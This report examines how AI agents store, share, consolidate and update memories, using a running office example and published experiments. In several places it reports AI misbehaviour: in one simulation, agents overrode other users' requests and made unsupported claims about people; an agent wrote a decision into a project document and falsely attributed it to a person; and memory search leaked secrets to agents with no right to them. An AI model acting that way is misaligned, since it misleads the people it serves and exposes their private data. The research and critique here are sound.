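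Much of the disagreement depends on whether better models will write notes that apply to new kinds of work. Continual-ARC doesn't settle this, because most of its runs used fairly small models, which stored whole solutions or very general advice rather than reusable parts. The familiar puzzles came from 400 rules that all use the same library of 160 basic operations, such as shifting an object or filling in cells, so notes on those operations might have helped with new puzzles. Lenton and colleagues cite an earlier system that saved general concepts from solved puzzles and did better than the same model without a memory.

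The case for training is strongest when many different tasks need the same skill, when there is enough reliable feedback to teach it, and when it will still be useful after the facts have changed. For example, many tasks involve reading order forms carefully, and that skill stays useful when the facts change. A single office would struggle to collect enough reliable feedback to teach it, but a vendor with thousands of customers might be able to.

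### Fast notes and slow training

Dorovatas and colleagues propose a design that uses both kinds of learning at different speeds. While the agent is working, it learns through its context window and a long-term memory, and the core model stays fixed. During quiet periods, once enough experience has built up, the system replays stored memories, trains the core model on what they have in common, tidies the memory, and frees up space.

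The proposed training is meant to improve the core model's general abilities rather than make it memorise every entry. In Ana's office, the date of the switch to Brightwell would stay in a note. After the agent had dealt with dozens of forms that listed paper in boxes, cases or pallets, training could teach it to look for the unit first. It would then need fewer notes to fill in the next form.

The design resembles a common account of human memory, in which other parts of the brain slowly extract general knowledge from what the hippocampus has recorded, partly during sleep. That does not show the design will work in software, and the paper does not test its framework with an experiment. Engram's results support one part of the design, since general skill in the weights remained useful while the notes changed.

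The hardest decision is what to train on. Dorovatas and colleagues suggest that designers could write rules for choosing or that the model could learn to choose, but they leave the details open. Suppose a note wrongly says that Brightwell's form counts single boxes. Ana can fix the note by changing one line, but once the model has trained on a year of orders that followed it, she would have to retrain the model or go back to an older version. A developer therefore has good reason to wait until memories have proved reliable in use before training on them.

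## What changes when several agents share a memory?

Ana told only the requests agent about Brightwell, but the purchasing agent placed the right order in July because all three agents in her office read the same store of notes. A team could also give each agent a private memory, or use both kinds. The choice affects how news spreads, how easily one agent can damage another's records, and what happens when two people want different things.

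### Three arrangements

| | Private memories | One common store | Private stores with a shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the bookkeeping agent learns about Brightwell | The requests agent sends it a message | It finds the note in the store | It finds the note, if the requests agent put it in the shared part |
| Main advantage | Each agent's notes fit its own job | One note reaches everyone | Agents share supplier records but keep their working notes apart |
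| Main risk | Someone forgets to send the message | Agents overwrite one another's notes, and one wrong note misleads all three | An agent keeps a note private that the others need |

In *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction from hardware, where processors can share one memory or each have their own. They expect private memories to diverge unless the agents deliberately synchronise them. They note that most real systems fall between the two extremes.

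Keeping agents' memories separate can waste a lot of work. *Turning Coding Sessions Into Shared Agent Memory* (Dolezal, 2026) examined 107 sessions in which programming agents worked on the same code library. The agents discovered 68 facts more than once, on different tasks. They learned about one build requirement in 59 sessions.

Dolezal's employer, Dosu, sells a shared memory. Dosu's own pages connected failures to fixes, but they also contained incorrect file paths and a claim that its citation didn't support. An earlier section explained that an agent with a private memory can copy its own errors. When agents share a memory, other agents can copy those errors too.

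### How an edit disappears

Suppose the store's record for Brightwell contains only the words "Printer paper". One morning, the purchasing agent tries to add what it has learned about the order form, and the bookkeeping agent tries to add the payment terms.

| Time | Purchasing agent | Bookkeeping agent | Record in the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Reads the record | Reads the record | "Printer paper." |
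| 10:02 | Saves its edited copy | Still working | "Printer paper. The form counts cases of two boxes." |
| 10:03 | | Saves its edited copy | "Printer paper. Pay within 30 days." |

The bookkeeping agent started from the 10:00 version, so saving its copy erased the line about cases. Database engineers call this a lost update. Neither agent wrote anything false or received an error message. Without that line, the purchasing agent may type 10 again next month and receive twenty boxes.

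Anthropic found that when several agents filled in a shared table of contract terms at the same time, the table kept only 41 of the 57 facts it needed, according to Lorica. A rebuilt version with one page per contract had all 57. The new pages also quoted the contracts word for word, so the separate pages may not account for the whole improvement.

Separate pages help because two agents seldom need to edit the same one at once. The store can also number the versions of each record and accept an edit only if the agent read the latest version. It would then refuse the bookkeeping agent's edit at 10:03 and make the agent read the record again. A third option is to let an agent lock a record, which makes the other agents wait until it has finished.

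Databases have used both methods for decades, but an agent loses much more work when it has to start again. Escriva's *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem* describes how the database company Chroma dealt with this in Foundation, a memory product in which many agents edit one wiki. A database operation usually takes less than a second, and a retry just runs the same code. An agent may spend minutes finding and reading pages before it edits them, and a retry repeats all that reasoning.

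A simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose that other agents change one of the pages an agent is relying on every ten minutes on average, at random times. The chance that at least one change occurs during a job of *t* minutes is

1 − e^(−*t*/10)

The chance of a version conflict is about 0.08% for a half-second job and 39% for a five-minute job, so a store that checked versions only at the end would reject about two in five of the five-minute jobs.

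Locks avoid that waste but can leave agents stuck. The purchasing agent might lock Brightwell's page and wait for Harlow's, while the bookkeeping agent holds Harlow's and waits for Brightwell's. Foundation makes the newer job give up its locks and try again later. A conventional database would also undo all of that job's work, but Foundation keeps the pages the agent has already edited.

The drawback is that another agent may see a half-finished change. For example, Brightwell's page might list Brightwell as the new supplier while Harlow's page still lists Harlow. Chroma's design allows this to avoid discarding valid edits. That seems reasonable for a wiki, but Ana would probably not want it for payments.

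### Consistency, access and ownership

A shared memory needs rules about when changes appear, who can read them and who can make them.

**Consistency** concerns what each agent sees after a change to the shared memory. Yu and colleagues divide it into two problems: when and in what order changes become visible to other agents, and what an agent should do if it finds conflicting versions. They argue that nobody has formally defined consistency for the memories of agent teams. This is difficult partly because notes can conflict in meaning without being versions of the same record. For example, "Ana buys paper from Brightwell" and "Renew the standing order with Harlow" could be in different files, and an agent couldn't detect the conflict by comparing version numbers.

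**Access scope** determines which agents can read a note. The bookkeeping agent may need to know what everyone earns, but the requests agent, which answers questions from the whole staff, should not be able to look it up.

**Write ownership** determines who can change a note. Ana's office could let only the purchasing agent edit notes on order forms and only the bookkeeping agent edit notes on payment terms. Other agents could read those notes and suggest corrections. This would have prevented the lost update above if the two kinds of note were in separate records. It would not help if two copies of the purchasing agent were running at the same time.

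### More agents or more experience?

A team of agents can improve its work by adding agents or by building up experience. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied both in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, using a memory system called LLMA-Mem. The system stores full records of past tasks, methods that worked on at least two similar tasks, and notes on each agent's strengths. An agent first looks for a suitable method and searches the full records only if it finds none. Methods with a higher success rate rank higher.

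The researchers gave teams of one, three, five and seven agents the same 16 research tasks, one after another. A language model scored each team's results and its communication. The table shows the main combined score, out of 100:

| Model | 1 agent | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.78 | 58.96 | 62.57 | 62.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.01 | 54.48 | 57.76 | 58.79 |
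| Qwen3-next-80B | 35.59 | 34.47 | 43.27 | 55.05 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.22 | 59.21 | 58.45 | 60.98 |

Seven agents beat one with every model, but they used five to seven times as many tokens. Wu and colleagues emphasise the cases where a smaller team did better, such as three agents outscoring five with Qwen3-32B. Those differences are mostly around a point or less, too small to mean much with only 16 tasks. Token use is a better argument for small teams, since going from five agents to seven with Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 23% more tokens and brought no improvement.

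The score is also an odd measure of learning because it gives early tasks more weight than later ones. After each task, the researchers calculate the team's average so far, and the final score is the average of those averages. With two tasks, the first would count for 75% of the score. With 16, the first counts 54 times as much as the last. A team that starts well can therefore beat one that learns a lot.

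In a plain average of the same results, DeepSeek's lone agent scored 60.1 and its team of seven scored 63.5, so the gap shrinks from nearly ten points to about three. This suggests that the lone agent did badly at first and then caught up, which would support the idea that experience can partly replace extra agents. However, the order of the tasks or the treatment of failed ones might also explain the smaller gap. All these teams used LLMA-Mem, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of any catching up was due to memory.

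Wu and colleagues did compare LLMA-Mem with no memory in a larger experiment, which had 100 tasks each in coding, research and databases. The combined score rose in 11 of the 12 pairings of a model with a type of task, by about 1.5 points on average over all 12. Rival memory systems used up to 2.7 times as many tokens. (The paper calls this a reduction of 171.7%, presumably measured against LLMA-Mem's own use.)

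They also tried all three memory arrangements on the coding tasks, using Qwen3-32B:

| Arrangement | Combined score |
|---|---|
| No memory | 48.01 |
| Private memories | 49.43 |
| One common store | 48.62 |
| Private task records, shared methods | 46.92 |

Private memories did best, and the mixed arrangement did worse than no memory at all. Wu and colleagues think this happened because the agents had different roles. An agent that fixes bugs has little use for lessons from one that plans the work, and those lessons may crowd out better ones. The differences are small and come from one model on one kind of task, so this is weak evidence against sharing in general.

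### Sharing lessons between different systems

Sharing worked better in *EpiCon* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026), where the agents had the same job. Separate agent systems can use and add to a shared bank of lessons, even if they run on different models. The bank is organised as a tree, in which each leaf holds a lesson from one question, with its source and sometimes a relevant piece of an image. The branches group related lessons and summarise what they have in common.

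A small language model with 2 billion parameters maintains the tree. It files new lessons, merges overlapping groups and splits groups that have become too broad. It also writes the summaries, but fixed software determines whether a summary can become a general rule, based on how many lessons support it and how many conflict with it.

In Ana's office, one leaf might record that quantities on Brightwell's form are in cases, and another that quantities on the toner supplier's form are in packs of four. The branch above them could hold the rule "Check the unit before entering a quantity." When a new task arrives, the software finds rules and specific lessons similar in meaning to it, and the small model chooses one, or none if none applies.

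Zeng and colleagues tested the memory bank on eleven benchmarks that involve images, including reading documents, turning charts into code and solving mathematics problems. They used two harnesses, OpenAI's Codex and one from DeepSeek, each with two models. The bank stayed fixed during the test, and each system had one attempt per question. Average scores were 1.7 to 4.9 points higher with the bank than with no memory.

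Some results on individual benchmarks differed greatly from the averages. Codex with the model Qwen3.8-27B had the 4.9-point gain, and nearly half of it came from one mathematics benchmark, where the score rose from 20.4 to 45.2. On one document benchmark, the same system's score fell from 79.5 to 66.1.

When a second harness added its lessons to the bank, the original system's average rose by a further 2.1 to 3.2 points. Some of that gain may simply reflect a larger bank, but the result shows that one system could use what another had learned.

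These systems were doing the same kind of work, whereas Wu and colleagues' agents were specialists, like Ana's purchasing and bookkeeping agents. Both of Ana's agents need to know who supplies the paper, but the purchasing agent's tricks for filling in forms would mostly clutter the bookkeeping agent's memory.

### Testing a shared memory in live use

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways a shared memory can fail and tests safeguards against them in MemClaw, a commercial memory service. The same group built both MemClaw and the software used to test it.

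| Failure | In Ana's office | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised leakage | The requests agent finds salary records | Each note has a scope, and the service checks it before returning the note |
| Stale propagation | The purchasing agent still sees Harlow after the switch | New notes become searchable as soon as the service has saved them |
| Persisting contradiction | Notes naming Harlow and Brightwell both look current | The newer note supersedes the older one |
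| Lost provenance | Nobody can tell where a note came from | Each note records its writer and the notes it came from |

A search in this design finds notes similar in meaning to the query, removes those the agent isn't allowed to see, identifies which are current, adds where each came from, and ranks what remains. The researchers tested the live service in May 2026.

A test of whether shared memory leaks secrets used four groups of six agents within one organisation. One agent in each group saved two secrets, one for its group and one for itself. All 24 agents then searched for all eight secrets, making 192 attempts. Search revealed the secret in 72 of the 164 attempts (44%) where the agent had no right to it, and failed to return it in 4 of the 28 where the agent did. These searches used an organisation-wide key and relied on a filter to restrict the results to one group.

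Agents could also fetch a note directly by its ID. An agent with permission to read only its own group's notes fetched one from another group this way. The service had identified the agent correctly but checked only that it belonged to the right organisation. MemClaw's developers fixed this the next day, and all 36 forbidden attempts failed in a new test, which did not cover search.

In a separate experiment, 80 searches by agents from other groups revealed nothing. The paper's abstract reports this result as "no observed cross-fleet leakage" ("fleet" is the paper's word for a group). The abstract does not mention that search leaked secrets 44% of the time in the other test, and the paper does not reconcile the two results.

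**Stale propagation.** Agents in the same group found new facts in 117 of 120 attempts and missed the other three because other notes ranked higher. In a timing test of eight new facts, each one appeared in the first search after the service had saved it. The delay came from saving, which typically took 1.8 seconds, though the slowest 1% of saves under heavy use took 19 seconds or more. An agent gets the new fact only if it searches again, so if the purchasing agent had already loaded the note about Harlow into its context window, it could still order from Harlow.

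**Contradictions.** When the researchers saved 200 pairs of conflicting statements, MemClaw's duplicate filter caused a problem before the service could compare them. The filter rejects a note that is too similar to an existing one. "Ana buys printer paper from Brightwell" differs from the January note only in the supplier's name, so the filter might discard it and leave Harlow as the only supplier on record.

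The service rejected 206 of the 400 statements. It accepted both statements in 90 pairs and marked the older one as outdated each time. It resolved 98 of the 200 contradictions, including eight that it matched across different pairs. Repetitive wording in the test caused some of the rejections, so the service might reject fewer real notes. Margalit and colleagues suggest checking for contradictions before duplicates, or making the duplicate filter less strict for structured facts.

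Ana would still have a problem, because the contradiction check covers only properties that the service treats as having one value at a time, such as the region where a program runs. An office can have two paper suppliers, so the service might not count a second one as a contradiction.

**Provenance** tracking was the clearest success. The researchers saved 50 chains of four notes, with each note derived from the one before, and could trace every chain back to its start with the right writer at each step. Earlier, faster runs had lost parts of some chains, so they had to save the notes more slowly, staying under the service's limit of ten per second.

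Knowing who wrote a note does not establish that it is true. *The decision was mine, except I never made it* (Ward, 2026) describes an agent following a decision that a project document attributed to Philip Ward. Ward had never made the decision and wanted the opposite. An earlier agent had added the line without recording that it was the source. MemClaw could have shown which agent wrote the line, but Ward would also have needed a link to the conversation in which he had supposedly decided. He caught the mistake only because he happened to be reading the agent's reasoning as it worked.

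Margalit and colleagues tested only one organisation's account and did not compare MemClaw with another service. They also didn't test whether one organisation could read another's notes, which would be the most damaging leak. They reported their own failures, which makes the study more credible, but independent tests would be stronger evidence.

### When people want different things

In September, Ben, who designs the company's brochures, tells the requests agent, "Get our paper from Harlow again. Theirs is heavier." His message is newer than Ana's and contradicts it. If newer statements always override older ones in the memory, Ben has changed the supplier for the whole office, perhaps without meaning to.

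A newer note should replace an older one only if the person who gave the newer instruction has the authority to change the older one. Ana can change her instruction about suppliers, and so can someone the company has put above her on purchasing. Ben can decide what his brochures need. The agent should record who gave each instruction and what it covers, for example "Ben wants heavy paper for brochures." It could then ask Brightwell for heavier paper, or ask Ana whether brochures can be an exception. If two people with equal authority over a purchase disagree, the agent should ask them to settle it.

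Conflicts between users remain even when each has a personal agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) simulated four settings in which people had to share something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Depending on the model and setting, agents overrode other users' requests, made unsupported claims about other people, or stalled as the team grew.

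Agents that shared a budget did better with a designated leader and clearly stated priorities. Blocking agents from placing group orders until they had read their messages also helped. These results support deciding in advance who has the final say, though they don't show who that should be. In Ana's office, the company has to make that decision and record it where all the agents can read it.

People who share an agent may also have different rights to information. *GateMem* (2026) is a benchmark for this problem, with 91 simulated histories set in hospitals, offices, schools and households. The office histories involve about 18 people each. The agent knows who is asking and what the access rules are, and it faces three kinds of test:

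- whether it gives correct, up-to-date answers to people entitled to them
- whether it withholds information from everyone else
- whether it stops revealing something after a user has asked it to forget it

The overall score multiplies the three results:

score = *U* × (1 − *A*) × (1 − *F*)

*U* is the share of legitimate questions the agent answers properly, *A* is the share of access tests it fails, and *F* is the share of forgetting tests it fails. An agent that answers 80% of legitimate questions properly and fails 20% of the access tests and 20% of the forgetting tests scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. An agent that refuses every question scores zero.

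None of the systems did well on all three. Putting the whole history in the context window often gave the best overall score but used many tokens. Systems that retrieved selected memories, including Mem0 and A-Mem, could use fewer tokens but still revealed private or deleted information. *GateMem* does not test whose instruction an agent should follow when two people are both entitled to give one. It would detect an agent that told Ben what Ana earns, but not one that let Ben replace her supplier.

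## Does rewriting memories between sessions correct errors or add them?

An agent that learns only from failure may repeat a mistake several times before it corrects the note that caused it. In consolidation, a model checks idle agents' notes against the original conversations and writes a revised set. This can remove an error before anyone acts on it, but it can also introduce an error into a correct note.

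### One night in Ana's office

Suppose Ana's agents have nothing to do overnight. A typical consolidation job has four steps:

1. The harness gives a model the existing notes and the transcripts of recent sessions.
2. The model looks for notes that repeat or contradict one another, and for notes that don't match the transcripts.
3. It merges the duplicates and corrects the errors.
4. It writes a new store, which the agents use from the next session.

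| Existing notes | What the transcripts show | New note |
|---|---|---|
| "Ana wants Brightwell for all office supplies" | She wrote "our printer paper" | "Ana wants Brightwell for printer paper" |
| "Ana buys printer paper from Harlow"; "Ana has switched to Brightwell" | The switch came on 3 June, after late deliveries | "Ana bought printer paper from Harlow until 3 June, then from Brightwell, because Harlow delivered late" |
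| "Brightwell's form counts cases of two boxes"; "For ten boxes from Brightwell, type 5" | Both notes describe the same form | "Brightwell's form counts cases of two boxes, so enter half the number of boxes" |

The first two corrections require the transcripts, because the notes don't show that Ana meant only paper or why she left Harlow. The third requires only the notes, but it could easily go wrong. For example, if the model shortened the result to "Enter half the number of boxes", the purchasing agent might halve its orders on every supplier's form.

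Consolidation can draw on many sessions by several agents, whereas compaction works on a single conversation with a single agent (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Compaction summarises that conversation so the agent can continue when its context window fills up.

### From sleep-time compute to dreaming

Researchers at the agent software company Letta and the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the term "sleep-time compute" in April 2025. A model can often answer a hard question better if it computes for longer, but the user has to wait. Sleep-time compute moves some of that work to idle periods, when the model reorganises material it already has. For example, the bookkeeping agent could total each supplier's invoices overnight, before Ana asks about them.

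The background process OpenAI added to ChatGPT in the same month was its first version of "dreaming". OpenAI did not consider dreaming good enough to replace the list of saved memories until it released a new version in June 2026. ChatGPT now keeps a prose profile with categories such as work and travel, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. After a trip, the system can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

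OpenAI reports that the new system is better than its predecessors at recalling facts, following preferences and accounting for the passage of time. The comparison is between whole memory systems, so it does not isolate the effect of rewriting. OpenAI also reduced the computing needed to offer dreaming to free users to about a fifth of its previous level, which suggests computing demands had been a serious obstacle.

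Anthropic released its own dreaming feature in May 2026 for Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes the feature as a scheduled process that looks for recurring mistakes, methods several agents have settled on, and preferences a team shares. Developers can let it update memory automatically or review the changes first.

According to a summary of Anthropic's documentation by the newsletter writer kenhuangus, each dream takes one memory store and 1 to 100 past sessions as input, and usually runs for minutes to tens of minutes. The dream produces a separate store and leaves the original unchanged, so a developer can discard a bad rewrite.

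Anthropic reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests by Harvey, a legal AI company whose agents use dreaming. The announcement gives no starting rate, but the rate cannot have been above 17%, since six times that would exceed 100%. The announcement also doesn't separate the effect of dreaming from the effects of the other features Harvey was using.

### A wrong note about a mountain

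Anthropic's best example of a correction comes from the video game *Pokémon Red*, and 机器之心 describes it in detail. The player has to cross Mount Moon from an entrance in the west to an exit in the east. A player who drops off a ledge near the entrance lands back on the road they came from and can't climb back up.

Claude used the Pokémon Center near the entrance as a landmark, but recorded it as being on the east side. When Claude left the building, it noted that it had finished with Mount Moon. A few steps later it dropped off the ledge. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so Claude attributed the setback to walking too far west and kept the wrong note.

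Anthropic then ran a dream on that memory folder. The model compared the notes with the session transcripts, found the mistake and rewrote the notes. With the new notes, the agent walked straight back to Mount Moon and reached Cerulean City on the far side. With the old notes, it returned to the earlier road three times, wrote that it should stop going in circles, and retreated to the town before the mountain. It had not reached Cerulean City when the run ended.

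This comparison is fairly clean because the agents started from the same folder, with and without the correction. But it is only one example, and Anthropic picked a folder it knew contained an error, so it doesn't show how often dreaming would find such errors or damage correct notes.

### When a wiki is worth building

Consolidation can also produce a new kind of memory. Dreaming produced the wiki mentioned earlier, which Claude Opus 5 used to answer questions about documents from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought. There were about 350,000 files, totaling 420 million tokens. Agents built the wiki over as many as 128 sessions, writing linked pages, merging duplicates and checking statements against the files.

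More building sessions made the wiki much more useful. An agent that could read only the wiki met 13% of the grading criteria after two sessions and 48% after 128. Search alone still did better, at 53%, so the wiki worked best as a guide to the files. Combining it with search raised the score and saved about 20,000 tokens per question.

Whether this repays the computing spent on building the wiki depends on how many questions people ask. Suppose each of the 128 sessions used a million tokens, which is an invented figure. The wiki would repay that cost after

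128,000,000 / 20,000 = 6,400 questions

An office that asked three questions a day would need almost six years to recoup the expense of the wiki. Better answers might justify the expense sooner, but the agents would also have to keep updating the wiki as the files changed.

How much the wiki helps also depends on the type of question. Anthropic ran further tests with Harvey LAB, a legal benchmark. On 24 questions about company mergers, Claude scored 87% with the wiki and 73% with search alone. More than half of these questions required information from several files. The wiki brought no clear gain on the task mentioned earlier, which was writing a legal brief.

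In another case, Claude was supposed to condense ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into a wiki. The wiki came to 68 pages and 203 kilobytes, 1.77 times the length of the documents, so an agent would have had less to read in the originals.

Dreaming can also promote a note to the text that the harness loads at the start of every session. The agent then doesn't have to search for the note, but any error in it is loaded every time too. The space for this text is limited. Claude Code, for example, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main automatic memory file. Much of dreaming therefore consists of keeping the text short by moving details elsewhere and leaving links to them.

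### Bad lessons from correct solutions

An agent can get worse by consolidating its memories even when every experience it learns from is good. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* by giving models either correct solutions or records of problems they had already solved. Wrong records therefore did not cause the decline, though they explained much of the damage in Xiong and colleagues' experiments.

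In the most striking experiment, GPT-5.4 started with 19 grid puzzles that it had solved without any memory. It turned the correct solutions into written lessons, updating them after each puzzle, and went through the set ten times. With those lessons in its context window, it solved only about 54% of the same puzzles. (In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues write that it failed on 54%, but the results in the body of the paper show that this was its accuracy.)

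The researchers had chosen the 19 puzzles because the model solved them, so it would probably fail a few on another attempt anyway. A larger test gives stronger evidence of the decline. It used 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory, though not on every attempt. Over ten runs, its average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. The choice of puzzles cannot explain the fall between the first round and the tenth.

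Zhang and colleagues also compared three schedules for turning the same records into lessons:

- **Static-All:** the model consolidates the whole collection in one pass.
- **Static-Group:** it consolidates each type of task separately, and the software joins the results.
- **Stream:** it updates the lessons after each small batch, as an agent in continuous use would.

On simulated household tasks, Stream scored 17 to 38 percentage points below a single pass over the whole collection. Consolidating each type of task separately worked better than mixing them. On the 19 puzzles, a model that received the whole collection at once stayed at 100% through 50 rounds of refreshing the lessons. The number of rewrites therefore cannot be the whole explanation. How much of the original evidence the model receives each time also matters.

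Consolidation can help at first and do damage later, so a trial that ends early can make it look like a clear success. On simulated science experiments, with four records per update, scores rose until about the twentieth update and then declined. On a shopping benchmark, an agent succeeded 64% of the time with lessons from 8 examples and 20% of the time with lessons from 128, the same rate as with no memory.

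### How a good lesson goes bad

Zhang and colleagues identify three ways the lessons went wrong. One is misgrouping, in which the model combines experiences that don't belong together. For example, it might merge the lessons about Brightwell's cases of two and the toner supplier's packs of four into "Order forms count pairs." In the experiments, a model that had to consolidate eight new examples at every step often merged different types of puzzle. When it could keep the examples separate, it eventually collected all six types, though only after 568 examples, so it could tell the types apart if it had enough time and didn't have to summarise straight away.

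Another is interference, in which the model drops the conditions under which a lesson applies and the lesson then misleads the agent on other tasks. For example, "On Brightwell's form, enter half the number of boxes" could become "Enter half the number of boxes." In a sequence of 15 science tasks, a memory that combined everything up to that point accumulated overgeneral notes about five times as fast as memories built from one task at a time. A language model counted the notes, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

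The opposite error is overfitting. If everyone in the office orders ten boxes at a time, the purchasing agent might reduce its experience to the rule "Type 5 on Brightwell's form", which would be wrong the first time someone wanted twenty. After an agent practiced repeatedly on one family of puzzles, its lessons still worked on exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

A single bad entry can lower an agent's success rate. In the shopping benchmark, a stored workflow led the agent to keep clicking "Next" when it should have clicked "Buy Now". The agent's success rate rose when the researchers deleted that workflow.

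To find out which part of an update did the damage, they limited what GPT-5.4 could see or change each time:

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite earlier lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons while seeing the earlier ones | 50.0% |
| Add or delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the original records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

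These figures don't clearly support Zhang and colleagues' claim that rewriting is the most damaging single step. When the model could only add lessons, accuracy rose by 6.8 points. Hiding the earlier lessons as well raised it by another 20 points. This suggests that early mistakes did much of their harm by influencing later lessons, even when the old ones stayed unchanged. Deleting lessons also helped, as deleting poor records did for Xiong and colleagues.

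### Fifty rewrites, or one bad one

Even a careful model can lose a detail if it rewrites a note often enough. Suppose Ana's reason for leaving Harlow has a 98% chance of surviving each nightly rewrite. If every rewrite is independent and a lost detail never returns, the chance that it survives 50 of them is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

The chance that the reason for the office's switch of supplier survives falls below one half after 35 rewrites. The office switched on 3 June, so the reason would more likely than not have disappeared by 23 July.

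Now suppose the model also rereads the June transcript every night and, if the reason is missing, has a 10% chance of noticing and restoring it. Let *p* be the probability that the note contains the reason. In the long run, *p* settles where

*p* = 0.98*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.1/0.12 ≈ 0.83

A check that usually misses the problem would still keep the reason in the note 83% of the time, but it works only while the model can see the June transcript. If the office ran ten sessions a day, the 100 most recent sessions would cover only ten days, so someone would have to include older ones.

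A model can also lose almost everything in its memory in a single rewrite. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Qizheng Zhang et al., 2025) calls this context collapse. In one example, a model rewrote its entire memory after each task in a set of simulated everyday apps. After 60 steps, the memory held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved without this kind of memory.

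Their remedy, ACE, divides the memory into separate entries, each with an identifier and counts of how often it has helped and harmed. A model proposes changes to particular entries, and ordinary software applies them. The other entries stay the same, so adding a lesson about toner cannot erase the one about Brightwell's form.

Itemised updates prevent sudden losses, but they don't ensure that each entry is true. The faulty-memory study followed seven memory systems over time, including ACE, and each fell from its peak in at least one test. This is weak evidence of decline, since scores vary by chance and some tests went better than others. But itemising may still not be enough, because the experiment with restricted updates shows that an agent that only adds entries can base new ones on old mistakes.

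### Why the results differ

Anthropic's model repaired a note and built a useful wiki, while Zhang and colleagues' models spoiled lessons drawn from correct solutions. The quality of the models might seem to explain this. In one of the study's experiments, the much weaker GPT-5-nano took over a memory that GPT-5.4 had written and gradually made it worse. However, stronger models also declined when they ran in a programming agent that could inspect, revise and delete its own memory:

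| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Part of each decline is probably chance, because the researchers chose the best score after seeing the results. Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above its score without memory, although a caption in the paper describes every model as falling to that level or below. Still, GPT-5.5 scored ten points lower than it did without memory, so a capable model is not enough to make consolidation safe.

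Access to the original evidence probably explains more. In the Pokémon example, the model could check its note against the transcripts, and the agents that built the wiki could return to the company's files. In the Stream schedule, the model mostly had its own earlier lessons and the latest batch of records. The wiki kept improving through 128 editing sessions, which suggests that repeated rewriting isn't always harmful. But the agents were also adding pages about files they had not covered before, and those additions could have hidden some damage to older pages.

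Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether rewriting corrects or adds errors in ChatGPT's memories. OpenAI says dreaming draws on chat history, but does not explain in its announcement whether each update starts from the chats or from the previous profile.

The memories also differed in content. Anthropic's examples mostly involved facts that a model could look up, such as which side of a mountain a building was on, whereas Zhang and colleagues' models had to work out general methods from particular solutions. A transcript rarely contains a line that proves a general rule, so a model has less to check the rule against.

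The timing also differs, since dreaming usually runs between sessions, while many of the systems in the faulty-memory study update after every task. Delaying consolidation reduced the damage in that study but didn't eliminate it. When agents could choose whether to keep, delete or consolidate their records, they kept most of them and wrote few general lessons. These agents were about twice as accurate as agents that had to consolidate every time, but no more accurate than an agent that could not consolidate at all.

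Consolidation may not be worth doing if an agent can keep its records. On two of the study's benchmarks, a set of everyday apps and the household tasks, 26 of 28 scores from systems that write lessons were below the best score from stored records of individual attempts. The records had some advantage because their score was the best from six ways of selecting them. Kumar similarly reports that dreaming adds nothing over searchable logs when the model is strong.

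However, Zhang and colleagues put every stored record in the context window, so their agents never had to find the right one. They acknowledge that this won't remain possible as an agent's history grows. Anthropic's wiki addressed this problem for 420 million tokens of files, more than any model could read at once, and it improved on search.

For a small office, the safer arrangement is to keep the transcripts, write each new set of notes to a separate store, and consolidate once enough related experience has built up. The model should also link each note to the messages it came from, so that the next rewrite can start from what Ana wrote.

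Even a complete transcript records only what reached the agents. If Ana had phoned Brightwell in August to cancel the arrangement and not told the agents, a model could reread every session that night and find that the note about Brightwell agreed fully with the evidence.

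## Why do agents act on memories that are out of date?

In July, a member of staff asks for ten boxes of paper, and the purchasing agent orders them from Harlow. The January note was true when an agent wrote it, but Ana's message of 3 June made it stale. Four different faults could lead to the same wrong order:

| Fault | What the external memory holds | What the model sees in July |
|---|---|---|
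| No agent recorded the change | Only the note about Harlow | Harlow |
| The system added the new note but left the old one current | Two notes that both look current | Whatever the search returns |
| The search returned the old note and missed the new one | Both notes | Harlow |
| The model had both notes and chose wrongly | Both notes | Harlow and Brightwell |

Each fault needs its own repair, since a better search can't find a note that nobody wrote. One fault can also lead to another. If an old note still looks current, the search may return it and the model may use it.

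### Losing the update in a long conversation

Patel (2026), in *Supersede*, tested how well models keep track of changed facts when they have to rely on short notes. The questions came from LongMemEval, in which a person mentions a fact in one session and a new value in a later one. In the full-context condition, the model could read all the relevant sessions. In the other, it read one session at a time, rewrote a set of notes limited to 300 characters, and answered from the notes alone. Each model answered 78 questions, with about two sessions per question:

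| Model | Full context | Notes only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 77% |

The stronger models were better at reading the sessions, but even GPT-5.4 scored 15 points lower when it had to use notes. In many of the errors, the fact was missing from the notes. When asked where someone called Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her.

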